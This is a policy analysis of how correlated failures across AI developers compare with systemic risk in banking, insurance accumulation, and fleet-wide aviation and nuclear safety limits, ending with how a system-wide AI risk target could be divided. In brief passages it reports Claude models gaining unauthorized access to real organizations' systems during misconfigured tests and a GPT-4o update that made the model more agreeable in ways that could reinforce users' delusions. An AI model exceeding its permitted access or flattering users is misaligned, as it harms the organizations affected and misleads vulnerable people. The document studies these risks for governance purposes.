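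### Why five developers are too few

The condition that clearly fails for AI is that the portfolio must consist of many small loans. Vasicek requires the sum of the squared portfolio shares to be close to zero. For *n* equal loans the sum is 1/*n*, so for five equal developers it is 0.2. Vasicek tested his formula on a real bank's 479 loans, some of them so large that the sum was 0.039, about the same as for 26 equal loans. The formula still fitted the worst losses reasonably well. Lucas, Klaassen and Spreij (1999), in *An analytic approach to credit risk*, found that a similar approximation needs about 300 loans if they are fairly alike and about 800 if they vary, far more than the expected number of frontier AI developers.

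Gordy's calculations suggest that a portfolio's small size matters most when each default is unlikely. For 200 very risky loans, the formula for an infinitely large portfolio gives required capital of 37.1 percent, close to the correct 37.7 percent. For 200 loans with only a 0.06 percent chance of default each, it gives 0.36 percent, half the correct 0.72 percent. Severe AI failures should also be unlikely, and there are far fewer than 200 developers.

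For five developers with a 1 percent risk each and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 14.6 percent of the five, or about 0.7 of a developer. In a direct calculation with the same model, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.3 percent, and the chance that at least three fail is about 0.02 percent. Two developers, or 40 percent of the industry, therefore fail in the one-in-a-thousand year. Gordy found a simple and accurate surcharge for portfolios of moderate size, but no equally simple correction for several common factors. AI probably has several too, since a universal jailbreak, a faulty test and a flaw in a popular base model would each affect a different group of developers.

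The choice of model matters even more than the number of developers. Under Vasicek's model, all five developers fail in the same year about once in two million years. Under the common-cause model used earlier, in which a tenth of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, they do so once in a thousand years. The two models give nearly the same chance of at least one failure, 4.7 percent under Vasicek's and 4.5 percent under the common-cause model. They differ on joint failures because even a very bad year in Vasicek's model raises each developer's risk only to 10 or 20 percent, whereas the common cause raises it to 100 percent. A recession resembles a very bad year in Vasicek's model, while an attack that works on every developer's AI resembles the common cause.

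A limit on the loss in a one-in-a-thousand year also leaves out anything rarer. Suppose all five developers always fail together, with a chance of 0.05 percent per year. The one-in-a-thousand year then has no failures, so the measured risk is zero. Gordy points out this defect and compares the measure with expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 0.1 percent of years and would be 2.5 failures here. Charges based on expected shortfall also add up under the same two conditions, so regulators would lose nothing by switching to it.

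### Safer banks that are more alike

Capital rules of this kind protect a single bank against defaults by its borrowers. Before 2008, regulators mostly assumed that protecting every bank this way would keep the financial system stable. *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* describes how they came to reject this as a "fallacy of composition", the mistake of assuming that a whole has the properties of its parts. Many banks had invested in similar mortgage-related securities. When some banks sold theirs at a loss, prices fell and weakened the others, including banks that had looked safe on their own. *Systemic risk and individual risk* likewise traces the new system-wide rules to the failings of supervision aimed at individual institutions.

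Selling turned a shared exposure into a collapse. *A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives* distinguishes systemic risk in the financial sense from systematic risk, which comes from factors that affect the entire economy. Vasicek's *Y* represents only systematic risk, and in his model one borrower's default cannot cause another's.

Banks can also become more alike by trying to be safe. In 2010, the economist Wolf Wagner showed that diversification can make each bank less likely to fail but a systemic crisis more likely, because banks that spread their money over the same assets end up with similar portfolios. Beale and colleagues examined the same conflict in 2011 in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the dilemma as one in which making individual banks safer may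 make the system more dangerous.

For example, two banks can invest in two assets. In a given year, each asset independently loses 20 percent of its value with probability 9 percent and 40 percent with probability 1 percent. A bank fails if it loses more than 15 percent of its investments.

| What the banks hold | Each bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One asset each, and not the same one | 10% | 1% |
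| Half of each asset | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 70% in the same asset, 30% in the other | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 70% in different assets, 30% in the other | 1.9% | 1% |

In one example, two banks that each hold a different asset both switch to holding half of each. Each bank becomes much less likely to fail, but a joint failure becomes almost three times as likely. This diversification is worse for society only if a joint failure does more than ten times the harm of a single failure.

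In the last two rows, each bank's own risk is 1.9 percent whether or not it favors the same asset as its competitor. A rule about each bank's own risk therefore gives banks no reason to choose different assets, although doing so would nearly halve the chance of a joint failure. Beale and colleagues recommend encouraging banks to diversify in different ways. In their models, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk the banks take and how much their holdings differ.

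These results are theoretical and hold only if banks draw on a common pool of assets and a joint failure costs more than the same number of separate ones. *Inefficient Diversification* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where banks lose money by selling assets in a hurry and depositors dislike risk. AI developers also draw on a common pool, in their case of safety techniques. But a bank can usually switch to another asset at little cost, while a developer that switches techniques may have to accept a worse one.

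### Measures, surcharges and stress tests

To regulate the whole system, supervisors need to know how much each bank contributes to the system's risk. One measure, CoVaR, compares the financial system's loss in a very bad case when a given bank is in distress with the loss when that bank is in its normal state. If the system's one-in-a-hundred loss is 7 percent with the bank in distress and 4 percent with it in its normal state, the bank's score is 3 percentage points. Another measure, marginal expected shortfall, is a bank's average loss on the market's worst days. Both usually rely on share prices.

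Acharya and colleagues, who proposed marginal expected shortfall, found that banks with high scores before the crisis tended to lose more during it. But different measures rank banks differently, and share prices can be stable just before a crisis. The scores also measure only association, so a bank that loses value whenever the system does may be harmed by a crisis without helping to cause it.

The same idea works for AI developers. If a common cause accounts for a tenth of each developer's risk, then learning that one has failed raises the chance that all five fail in the same year from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent. If their failures were independent, it would raise the chance only to one in a hundred million. A regulator would have to estimate these probabilities from a model of how the developers' systems fail, because share prices mostly reflect harm to a company's owners rather than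 to everyone else.

Surcharges on large banks are simpler. Regulators score the biggest international banks on their size, cross-border business, links to other institutions, complexity, and how hard their services would be to replace. High-scoring banks must hold extra capital equal to 1 to 3.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. An equivalent for AI might be a stricter threshold for a developer whose model or methods many others use.

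The largest banks entered the 2020 pandemic with far more capital than they had in 2007 and kept lending, but governments and central banks were also supporting borrowers, so this is weak evidence that the surcharges work. Credit Suisse was subject to a surcharge and still collapsed in 2023, and European Central Bank researchers found that some banks cut back certain activities around the date when regulators measured them. More fundamentally, a surcharge based on size misses smaller firms that are alike. Silicon Valley Bank was too small to count as globally important. It failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds, as they had at many other American banks. Signature Bank failed two days later, and several others came under pressure.

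Regulators can stress-test banks by giving them all the same hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculating whether each would have enough capital left. This shows which banks would be in trouble at the same time. In 2009, American regulators tested 19 large banks this way and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Confidence in the banks recovered afterwards, though the government had also promised to supply capital that investors wouldn't. European regulators were less successful. The Belgian-French bank Dexia easily passed their test in July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October.

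A common test can also make banks more alike, if they all adjust their business to pass it. For many years, the Federal Reserve kept some details of its stress-test models secret, partly because it feared that banks would copy the models and share their errors. Similarly, if AI regulators gave every developer the same scenarios, the results would be easier to compare, but developers could all miss the same dangers. Nagaraj and Lee favor reverse stress tests, in which the analyst starts from a disaster and works backward to its possible causes. This suits AI better when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, although someone must still imagine the disaster first.

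### Accumulation risk in insurance

Insurers depend on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. Accumulation risk is the danger that a single event will lead to claims on many of an insurer's policies because they are exposed to the same source of loss.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, they will exceed about $130 million in only one year in a thousand. If they follow Vasicek's model with a correlation of 0.2, that threshold is about $1.46 billion. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs about eleven times as much money in reserve when claims are correlated.

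An insurer can prepare for a $200 million loss at one large client, because the policy caps the payment and the insurer can pass much of it on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. But when thousands of claims arrive together, a limit on each policy doesn't usefully limit the total, and reinsurers receive claims from many insurers at once. A risk threshold for each AI developer has the same weakness when developers' failures are correlated.

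Several earlier examples drew on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 proposal for insuring AI, many of whose contributors work for insurers or brokers. It attributes part of the accumulation risk to market concentration: three developers supply more than 80 percent of the AI models that businesses use through online services, and three companies provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Even a subtle mistake could spread through such a market. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, and every product that used the updated model could have become more likely to reinforce users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew the change within about a week.

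Accumulation can also come from outside the technology. A court decision that made AI developers liable for a new kind of harm would raise the expected claims of many policyholders at once, even if their systems shared no technical flaw. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

Some features of the AI market reduce the risk. Many companies keep a second developer's model ready as a backup, and developers replace their models so often that a hidden flaw may disappear before anyone exploits it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports no major loss so far from an attack that works on AI systems in general. However, backups mainly help with outages, because switching models doesn't help if the second gives the same bad advice as the first.

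*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes concentration risk from correlation risk, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Concentration risk comes from depending on the same suppliers. Correlation risk is the risk that different systems make similar errors even though all of them are running normally. A company that counts its suppliers would detect only concentration risk. The study is evidence that a large insurer takes the problem seriously, but it rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't estimate how often such failures would happen or what they would cost.

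### Who pays after an exclusion

Most existing insurance policies were written before AI agents were common and don't mention them. Insurers may therefore have to pay for AI losses they never priced, which they call silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that silent coverage made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

Insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the exclusion forms submitted so far. The standard definition covers any machine-learning system that can "create content or responses", so it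 applies equally to a program that drafts letters and an agent that moves money.

Some insurers now sell separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the largest companies need ten to a hundred times as much coverage. It also recommends that such policies exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, at least for now. Insurers have good reason to exclude these losses, since they are the most likely to affect thousands of customers at once. But customers can do little to prevent model failures, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss.

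An exclusion protects the insurer from accumulation risk by leaving the loss with the customer or the victim, so the total risk to society does not fall and may even rise. After September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism coverage, which grounded some airlines and stopped construction projects whose lenders required insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers, investors and customers all withdrew at once. This worst-case estimate comes from people who want to sell AI insurance, and it depends heavily on how the economy reacts.

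The proposal recommends pooled and public insurance for the largest disasters. According to the proposal, private insurers would offer limited coverage for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. American nuclear power is insured in three layers: ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Because operators have to help pay for each other's accidents, they have a financial interest in each other's safety that per-developer thresholds do not give AI developers.

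A pool of five AI developers would be much weaker than this. If one failed, the other four could contribute, but if a shared flaw made all five fail, every member would need money and none could provide it. The pool would give developers a reason to watch each other, but no one could rely on it to pay for a joint failure.

### No history of defaults

Banks and their regulators can check the default probability and correlation in Vasicek's model against decades of loan defaults, but there are no comparable records for severe AI failures. A few quiet years aren't enough to estimate the correlation either, because more than two thirds of years in Vasicek's model have below-average losses.

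*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers in the 1970s priced the risk of nuclear accidents remarkably accurately despite having little data, with the help of engineers who inspected the plants. But a nuclear plant changes little over decades. According to the same proposal, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so even a good record of last year's incidents would soon describe systems that nobody uses. The proposal suggests relying on frequent technical tests instead, which would raise the problem of shared tests.

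AI also differs in what causes the bad years, because attackers adapt to a developer's defenses, whereas a recession isn't aimed at the weakest bank. Nagaraj and Lee therefore doubt that even a complete record of past attacks would put any upper limit on future ones.

### Harms that capital can't absorb

The comparison with banking breaks down most seriously over what happens after a failure. For a bank, capital works because it is in the same unit as the loss. If ρ(*X*) now stands for the risk of a position *X*, and the bank adds an amount *m* of capital, then

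$$\rho(X + m) = \rho(X) - m$$

Each dollar of bank capital offsets a dollar of loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, because many of the harms are irreversible and have no common unit. A developer with $10 billion in reserve could compensate fraud victims but could not bring back people killed in an attack its model made possible. Reserves would still have some use, since owners with more to lose have more reason to be careful.

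Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention reduces the part of the risk that is both shared and irreversible. Prevention means taking dangerous powers away from agents, or making fewer of them depend on the same model. Monitoring, detection and backups reduce other harms but leave this part unchanged. The conclusion is less surprising than the mathematics makes it seem, because Nagaraj and Lee assume from the start that review can't intercept an irreversible action. In practice, a person who has to approve a large payment or a change to a power grid can sometimes stop it, so the risk depends heavily on which controls operate before an agent acts.

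Their point about incentives doesn't depend on that assumption. A company that prevents an attack on its own agents also protects everyone the attack would have spread to, but it pays the whole cost itself. In their model, companies therefore spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the number of others a failure could reach.

Bank supervision methods transfer to AI better than bank capital rules do. American guidance on financial models requires "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the competence to find flaws, a reason to look for them, and enough influence to get them fixed. An outside evaluator who can test an AI model but can't delay its release lacks that influence. The guidance also calls for closer scrutiny of models that drive large or irreversible decisions, and for continued monitoring after approval.

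To address the shared part of the risk, Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single base model before problems occur. They don't estimate how much dependence would be too much, or what companies would lose by using a less capable model for variety. Bank regulators faced a similar trade-off between individual safety and diversity. The surcharges and stress tests they adopted mostly make banks hold more capital and do little to make them differ from one another.

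## How do aviation and nuclear regulators limit risk across a whole fleet?

Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numerical limits on catastrophic accidents for decades, so they have had to decide how a limit on each part relates to the risk of the whole. Aviation regulators started with an accident rate for a whole airplane and divided it among the ways its systems could fail. The best-known nuclear limit applies to a single reactor, so anyone who wants the total risk has to add up the risks from all reactors.

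### From one in a million to one in a billion

In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify the supersonic airliner Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them were caused by failures of an airplane's own systems, such as its flight controls. They concluded that system failures in the new design should cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, recounts this history in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

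To check that target directly, a manufacturer would have to analyze every system on the airplane together. The British regulators found this impractical. They assumed instead that an airplane has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

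EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which contains the equivalent European guidance, says regulators "arbitrarily" chose the figure of one hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions per airplane. An airplane with 200 such conditions, each exactly at the probability limit, would have twice the intended risk. The FAA also accepts calculated probabilities up to about three times the limit, because failure rates are rarely known precisely.

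AI researchers sometimes quote the aviation limit without mentioning the division by a hundred that produced it. Campos and colleagues describe one in a billion per flight hour as the FAA's acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equal to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. But that figure applies to each failure condition. The target for all system failures together was a hundred times looser, or one in about 1,140 years of flight, and it didn't cover accidents with other causes. An AI regulator who used one in a billion as the limit on all accidents would be far stricter than the aviation rule.

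### How manufacturers check for common causes

The hundred shares can be added even if the failures are not independent, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum. But few components fail as rarely as once in a billion hours, so designers add backups to meet the limit for each failure condition. They then multiply the failure probabilities, which assumes the failures are independent. Suppose two control channels each fail on 3 in 100,000 one-hour flights. If they are independent, both fail on 9 in 10 billion flights, which meets the limit. If 1 percent of failures disable both channels at once, both fail on about 3 in 10 million flights, 300 times the limit.

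The FAA therefore doesn't let manufacturers simply assume independence. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a "single failure" includes any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent. Manufacturers examine this in three separate studies:

- A zonal analysis covers equipment installed close together, where one leak or badly routed cable could damage several systems.
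- A particular-risk analysis starts from an outside event, such as a bird strike, a fire or a burst tire, and traces everything it could disable.
- A common-mode analysis looks for errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that would affect supposedly separate systems. Knight and Leveson's student programmers made errors of this kind.

Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the agency's rules partly because hidden failures had contributed to accidents. The FAA was also concerned that modern aircraft systems are so interconnected that separate rules for each system could miss a hazard. Under one accepted method, the chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed must stay below about one in a thousand. A backup that fails once per 100,000 hours then needs a check every 100 hours. AI safeguards need similar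 checks, since a software update could disconnect a filter without any visible sign.

### One aircraft type at a time

Even the looser target for a whole airplane is a rate per flight hour, so it permits twice as many accidents if airlines fly twice as much. The FAA intends that a catastrophic failure condition should never occur on any large airliner, but it judges compliance for one aircraft type at a time. If a popular type flies 100 million hours in its lifetime, a single condition at the limit has about a 10 percent chance of ever occurring. A hundred such conditions would cause ten accidents on average, and five equally popular types with a hundred conditions each would average fifty in total. The FAA stresses that its numbers aren't accident-rate goals, and it keeps them because safety in service has been acceptable.

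Aviation thus has the same gap as AI safety frameworks: the limit on one manufacturer's design doesn't depend on how many other designs are flying. When a whole fleet shares a flaw, regulators also rely on acting after the first failures. Every Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing hadn't classified a malfunction of this software as catastrophic, so the strictest requirements didn't apply. Two airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash. They had time to act after the first because the flaw did harm only when a sensor failed. An attacker who finds a flaw shared by several AI models can exploit all of them on the same day.

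### The American nuclear safety goals

After part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to write numerical safety goals, and it adopted the final version in 1986. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first limit came to about one in two million a year. The goals were never a regulation, as the NRC notes, but they influenced its decisions.

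These limits protect each plant's neighbors but don't cap the total risk nationwide. A hundred plants could all comply while exposing a hundred times as many people as one. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency's advisory committee made a similar point in 1985, saying that the cancer limit concerned individual risk because it didn't depend on how many people were affected.

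In 1980, the same committee had proposed limits on total harm, with a goal of fewer than two cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, somewhat more electricity than a large reactor generates in a year. The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2. One accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as much as about 4,000 accidents with one death each. The final numerical objectives included neither the limits on total harm nor the extra weight for large accidents.

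Deaths are difficult to predict, so the NRC also looked for a limit on an earlier step in an accident. Under its 1983 trial policy, the chance of a large-scale core melt should be below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The NRC dropped this figure from its 1986 policy, but its advisers recommended it again in 1987, and in 1990 the NRC made it a benchmark for judging regulations. Core melts serve as a proxy for harm to the public, much as capability thresholds do for harm from AI.

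Some early proposals derived the limit for one reactor from the risk across the whole fleet. In 1981, the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. It translated this into a limit of 10^-4 accidents per reactor per year, which for 200 reactors means one accident every 50 years. Engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, associated the same figure with events that had about an even chance of happening during the whole American nuclear program, which implies a program of about 7,000 reactor-years. By either reasoning, a larger fleet would need a stricter limit for each reactor.

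### What one in 10,000 means for 440 reactors

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had exactly the permitted chance of core damage, the expected number of events per year would be

$$440 \times 10^{-4} = 0.044$$

or one roughly every 23 years. Each plant's operator could still correctly describe its own risk as one event in 10,000 years.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the figure is an American benchmark, other countries' reactors differ, and many plants have calculated risks well below it. The calculations are also uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as the other, then reduced the ratio to two. Core damage doesn't always harm the public. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held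 back nearly all the radioactive material.

The historical record is too short to test the figure well. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. A rate of 10^-4 per reactor-year would produce two on average over that period, and if core failures were independent, the chance of five or more would be only about 5 percent. But three of the five were at Fukushima and had the same cause. At the same rate, the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 32 percent.

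### The beta-factor method

Reactor safety depends on backups, so engineers need to know how often a pump and its backup fail together. In the 1970s, Karl Fleming of General Atomic developed the beta-factor method to estimate this. The factor β is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables all its identical backups. If plant records contain 200 pump failures, and 20 of them came from causes that disabled both pumps, β is 0.1.

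Suppose each pump fails to start on 1 percent of the occasions when operators need it. Writing *Q* for this probability,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2 \approx 0.10\% + 0.01\% = 0.11\%$$

If the pumps failed independently, the result would be 0.01 percent. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the common cause would still disable all three 0.1 percent of the time. A pump with a different design or power source might help much more.

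The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, where a tenth of each AI developer's risk had a common cause. That share was an assumption, but nuclear engineers can estimate theirs from maintenance records. The method is crude for three or more components because it assumes that a common cause always disables all of them. Later versions use separate factors for events that disable two, three or more components.

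### Fukushima

Before 2011, most safety studies analyzed each reactor as if the other reactors at its site were running normally. On March 11 of that year, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three of the six reactors had been operating, and all three cores melted within days.

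The accidents also made one another worse. A hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to help cool other reactors. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared exhaust pipes into reactor 4's building and exploded there, although reactor 4 had no fuel in its core. Workers had to deal with several emergencies at once while radiation levels rose. An analyst who studied only reactor 4 would have had little reason to consider an explosion caused by reactor 3.

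Sharing also prevented damage. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived the flood, and operators used it to power reactor 5 as well. Both reactors shut down safely. Connections between reactors can therefore spread an accident or stop it, so the number of connections is a poor measure of the risk.

### Assessing several reactors together

In a multi-reactor assessment, analysts first separate events that can affect only one reactor from events that can affect several, such as floods and earthquakes. They then model the equipment and staff that the reactors share, and how an accident at one would hinder work at the others. Modeling shared equipment keeps analysts from counting it twice. If two reactors' separate assessments both rely on borrowing the same spare generator, each may be right about its own reactor, but the generator can't supply both at once.

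Suppose three reactors on one site each have a 10^-4 annual chance of core damage, and a fifth of that chance comes from floods that would damage all three cores.

| Annual chance of core damage | Independent reactors | A fifth of the risk from shared floods |
|---|---|---|
| At a given reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At one or more reactors | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 3,800 |
| At all three | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 50,000 |

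An inspector who checked each reactor against the limit would see no difference between the two sites. Assessing the whole site reveals the risk in the last row, which engineers can then reduce, for instance by moving generators to higher ground.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has published methods for such assessments since the accident, and Ontario Power Generation has carried one out for its Pickering plant in Canada. Limits on core damage still mostly apply to individual reactors. In 2012, the NRC also ordered American plants to prepare for losing power at every reactor on a site at once, which operators did largely with portable pumps and generators. A company's emergency plan for its AI models could likewise assume that its competitors are having emergencies at the same time and that outside experts are busy elsewhere.

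### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A calculation can show that 440 reactors at the limit would have an accident every 23 years, but it can't show whether that rate is tolerable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have taken over the decision about which risks are tolerable, which belongs to democratic institutions. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and write mainly about military AI. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and society's representatives should decide which ones to accept.

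According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies compare their technology to nuclear weapons but reject the strict thresholds that nuclear engineers accepted. They justify this by citing an arms race with China, although Starr worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union. The companies also borrow terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case", which means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Someone must set the acceptable level of risk before a safety case can be made. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set targets and lists them among its mitigations. A reader who knows the term from nuclear power might assume that the company had met an external standard when none exists.

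The history of the American nuclear goals supports the argument only in part. Industry groups proposed several of the numbers, including one in 10,000. Starr, by then at a research institute serving the electric utilities, wanted to rely heavily on plant owners' financial interest in avoiding accidents, with the NRC setting additional requirements. But according to the NRC history, the agency held workshops that included public interest groups, published drafts for comment and tried the goals for two years. It kept the 0.1 percent limit although many companies wanted 1 percent. The nuclear industry helped write the goals but, unlike AI companies with their frameworks, couldn't adopt them on its own authority.

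Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss many tests of dangerous capabilities as speculative, because Claude models have since gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during misconfigured tests. Their stronger criticism is that general tests can't establish safety in a particular use. Aviation regulators certify a specific airplane for specific conditions, whereas a general-purpose model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a weapons system.

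### What AI lacks

Aviation and nuclear risk limits depend on designs that change slowly. An aircraft type or a reactor may operate for decades, and a manufacturer that modifies a certified airplane must assess how the change affects its original safety analysis. AI developers replace their models far more often.

Slow change also lets failure data accumulate. Nobody could test an airplane for a billion hours, so engineers combine the failure rates of parts that have flown for years. AI developers have no comparable records, and they can't yet divide a model into parts with known failure rates.

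Aviation and nuclear companies also answer to a regulator that sets the acceptable level of risk. Campos and colleagues suggest that until AI has such a regulator, developers should state their risk tolerance, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms. A government could set a limit for AI before better data exist, as the British regulators did with their rough guess of a hundred failure conditions. But those regulators could correct a bad guess by watching the accident record, whereas the first accident recorded for AI might be a catastrophe.

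The aviation and nuclear numbers also leave out deliberate attacks. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider in these calculations, and the NRC left it out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Both industries handle attacks through separate security rules. Misuse is a central concern in AI safety frameworks, so a limit modeled on 10^-9 or 10^-4 would be much easier to justify for accidents than for the attacks most likely to affect several developers at once.

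## What would a system-wide risk target for AI require?

A system-wide risk target would limit the combined chance of harm from all developers' AI systems. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for one, but researchers have proposed several of the parts. The rules and numbers below for dividing such a limit among developers are illustrations, not published plans.

The published risk budgets each cover a single developer or system. Campos and colleagues describe risk tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities, so a company focused on coding might accept more risk of cyberattacks and less of everything else. *CENTRY* (2026) divides one AI system's budget among its datasets, hardware and models, and notes that the system's total risk can stay within the limit even if one component exceeds its share. Because these budgets don't limit risk across developers,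 five developers could each use one in full.

The closest published proposal is Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which argues that AI rules resemble bank rules before 2008 because they address individual models rather than risk that builds up across the industry. Under the proposal, a government clearinghouse would collect reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety failures from all developers, and each developer's obligations would tighten when the whole industry sped up. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, and it doesn't limit the total probability of harm.

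### Which harm, and over what period?

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, include "cascading, secondary, or simultaneous failures of frontier models" in their definition of intolerable risk. They warn that testing models one at a time can underestimate the risk, because models interact. However, each threshold they recommend applies to a single model. For weapons of mass destruction, for instance, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful than existing sources such as the scientific literature.

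A system-wide target requires every developer to define the harm in the same way. California's definition of catastrophic risk is a possible starting point, but it covers only the harm from a single incident. Suppose one jailbreak leads to five attacks through five developers' models, and each attack does $300 million of damage. The total is $1.5 billion, but none of the attacks would reach California's billion-dollar threshold if regulators treated them as separate incidents. A system-wide definition should add up harms that have the same cause.

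The period a target covers matters because small yearly risks accumulate. A constant limit of 1 percent per year allows a 9.6 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade. Risks also add up across types of harm. Separate 1 percent limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would together allow almost 3 percent per year. An international target would also have to account for differences in wealth. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford may be catastrophic for a poorer one, so a limit stated only in dollars would give poorer countries less protection.

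### Who should set the number?

In September and October 2024, researchers from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford asked experts who should set thresholds for advanced AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 of the 379 people invited. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
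|---|---|
| Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving the decision to companies and only mildly opposed leaving it to governments. But the question was about thresholds in general, not one limit for the whole industry. Most of the people invited belonged to an OECD network, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

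A system-wide limit is another reason not to leave the decision to companies, because no company has authority over the others' shares. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want independent bodies to set thresholds for the whole industry. They don't consider cross-industry initiatives independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. By that standard, the Frontier Model Forum could supply data for a target but shouldn't set it.

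### Setting a limit on something nobody can measure

The most obvious objection is that nobody can tell a yearly risk of 0.2 percent from one of 0.4 percent. Experts in the survey agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk were lacking (1.23), and agreed more strongly that companies might downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

The coarse bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend would help if regulators judged each developer by the top of its band. Suppose one band runs from 0.1 to 1 percent per year and the next from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. If five developers are all in the higher band, their risks total between 0.5 and 5 percent, so nobody can say whether they meet a 1 percent limit. If all five are in the lower band, the total is at most 0.5 percent, which meets the limit. Each developer would have to justify its band and write down its assumptions, but wouldn't have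 to defend an exact figure.

Judging every developer by the top of the band guards against a shared test that makes all their estimates too low, though it may seem too strict. Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, which seems the right standard for a first target. Such a target would be useful if it could show that total risk was ten times too high, even if it couldn't detect an excess of 10%.

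### Dividing 1 percent

Suppose a regulator wants at most a 1 percent chance per year that any developer has a severe failure. If *n* developers fail independently and each has the same risk *p*, the largest permitted value is

$$p = 1 - 0.99^{1/n}$$

This gives each of five developers about 0.2 percent and each of ten about 0.1 percent. The regulator starts with a total and divides it among developers, much as British aviation regulators divided an accident rate among a hundred failure conditions.

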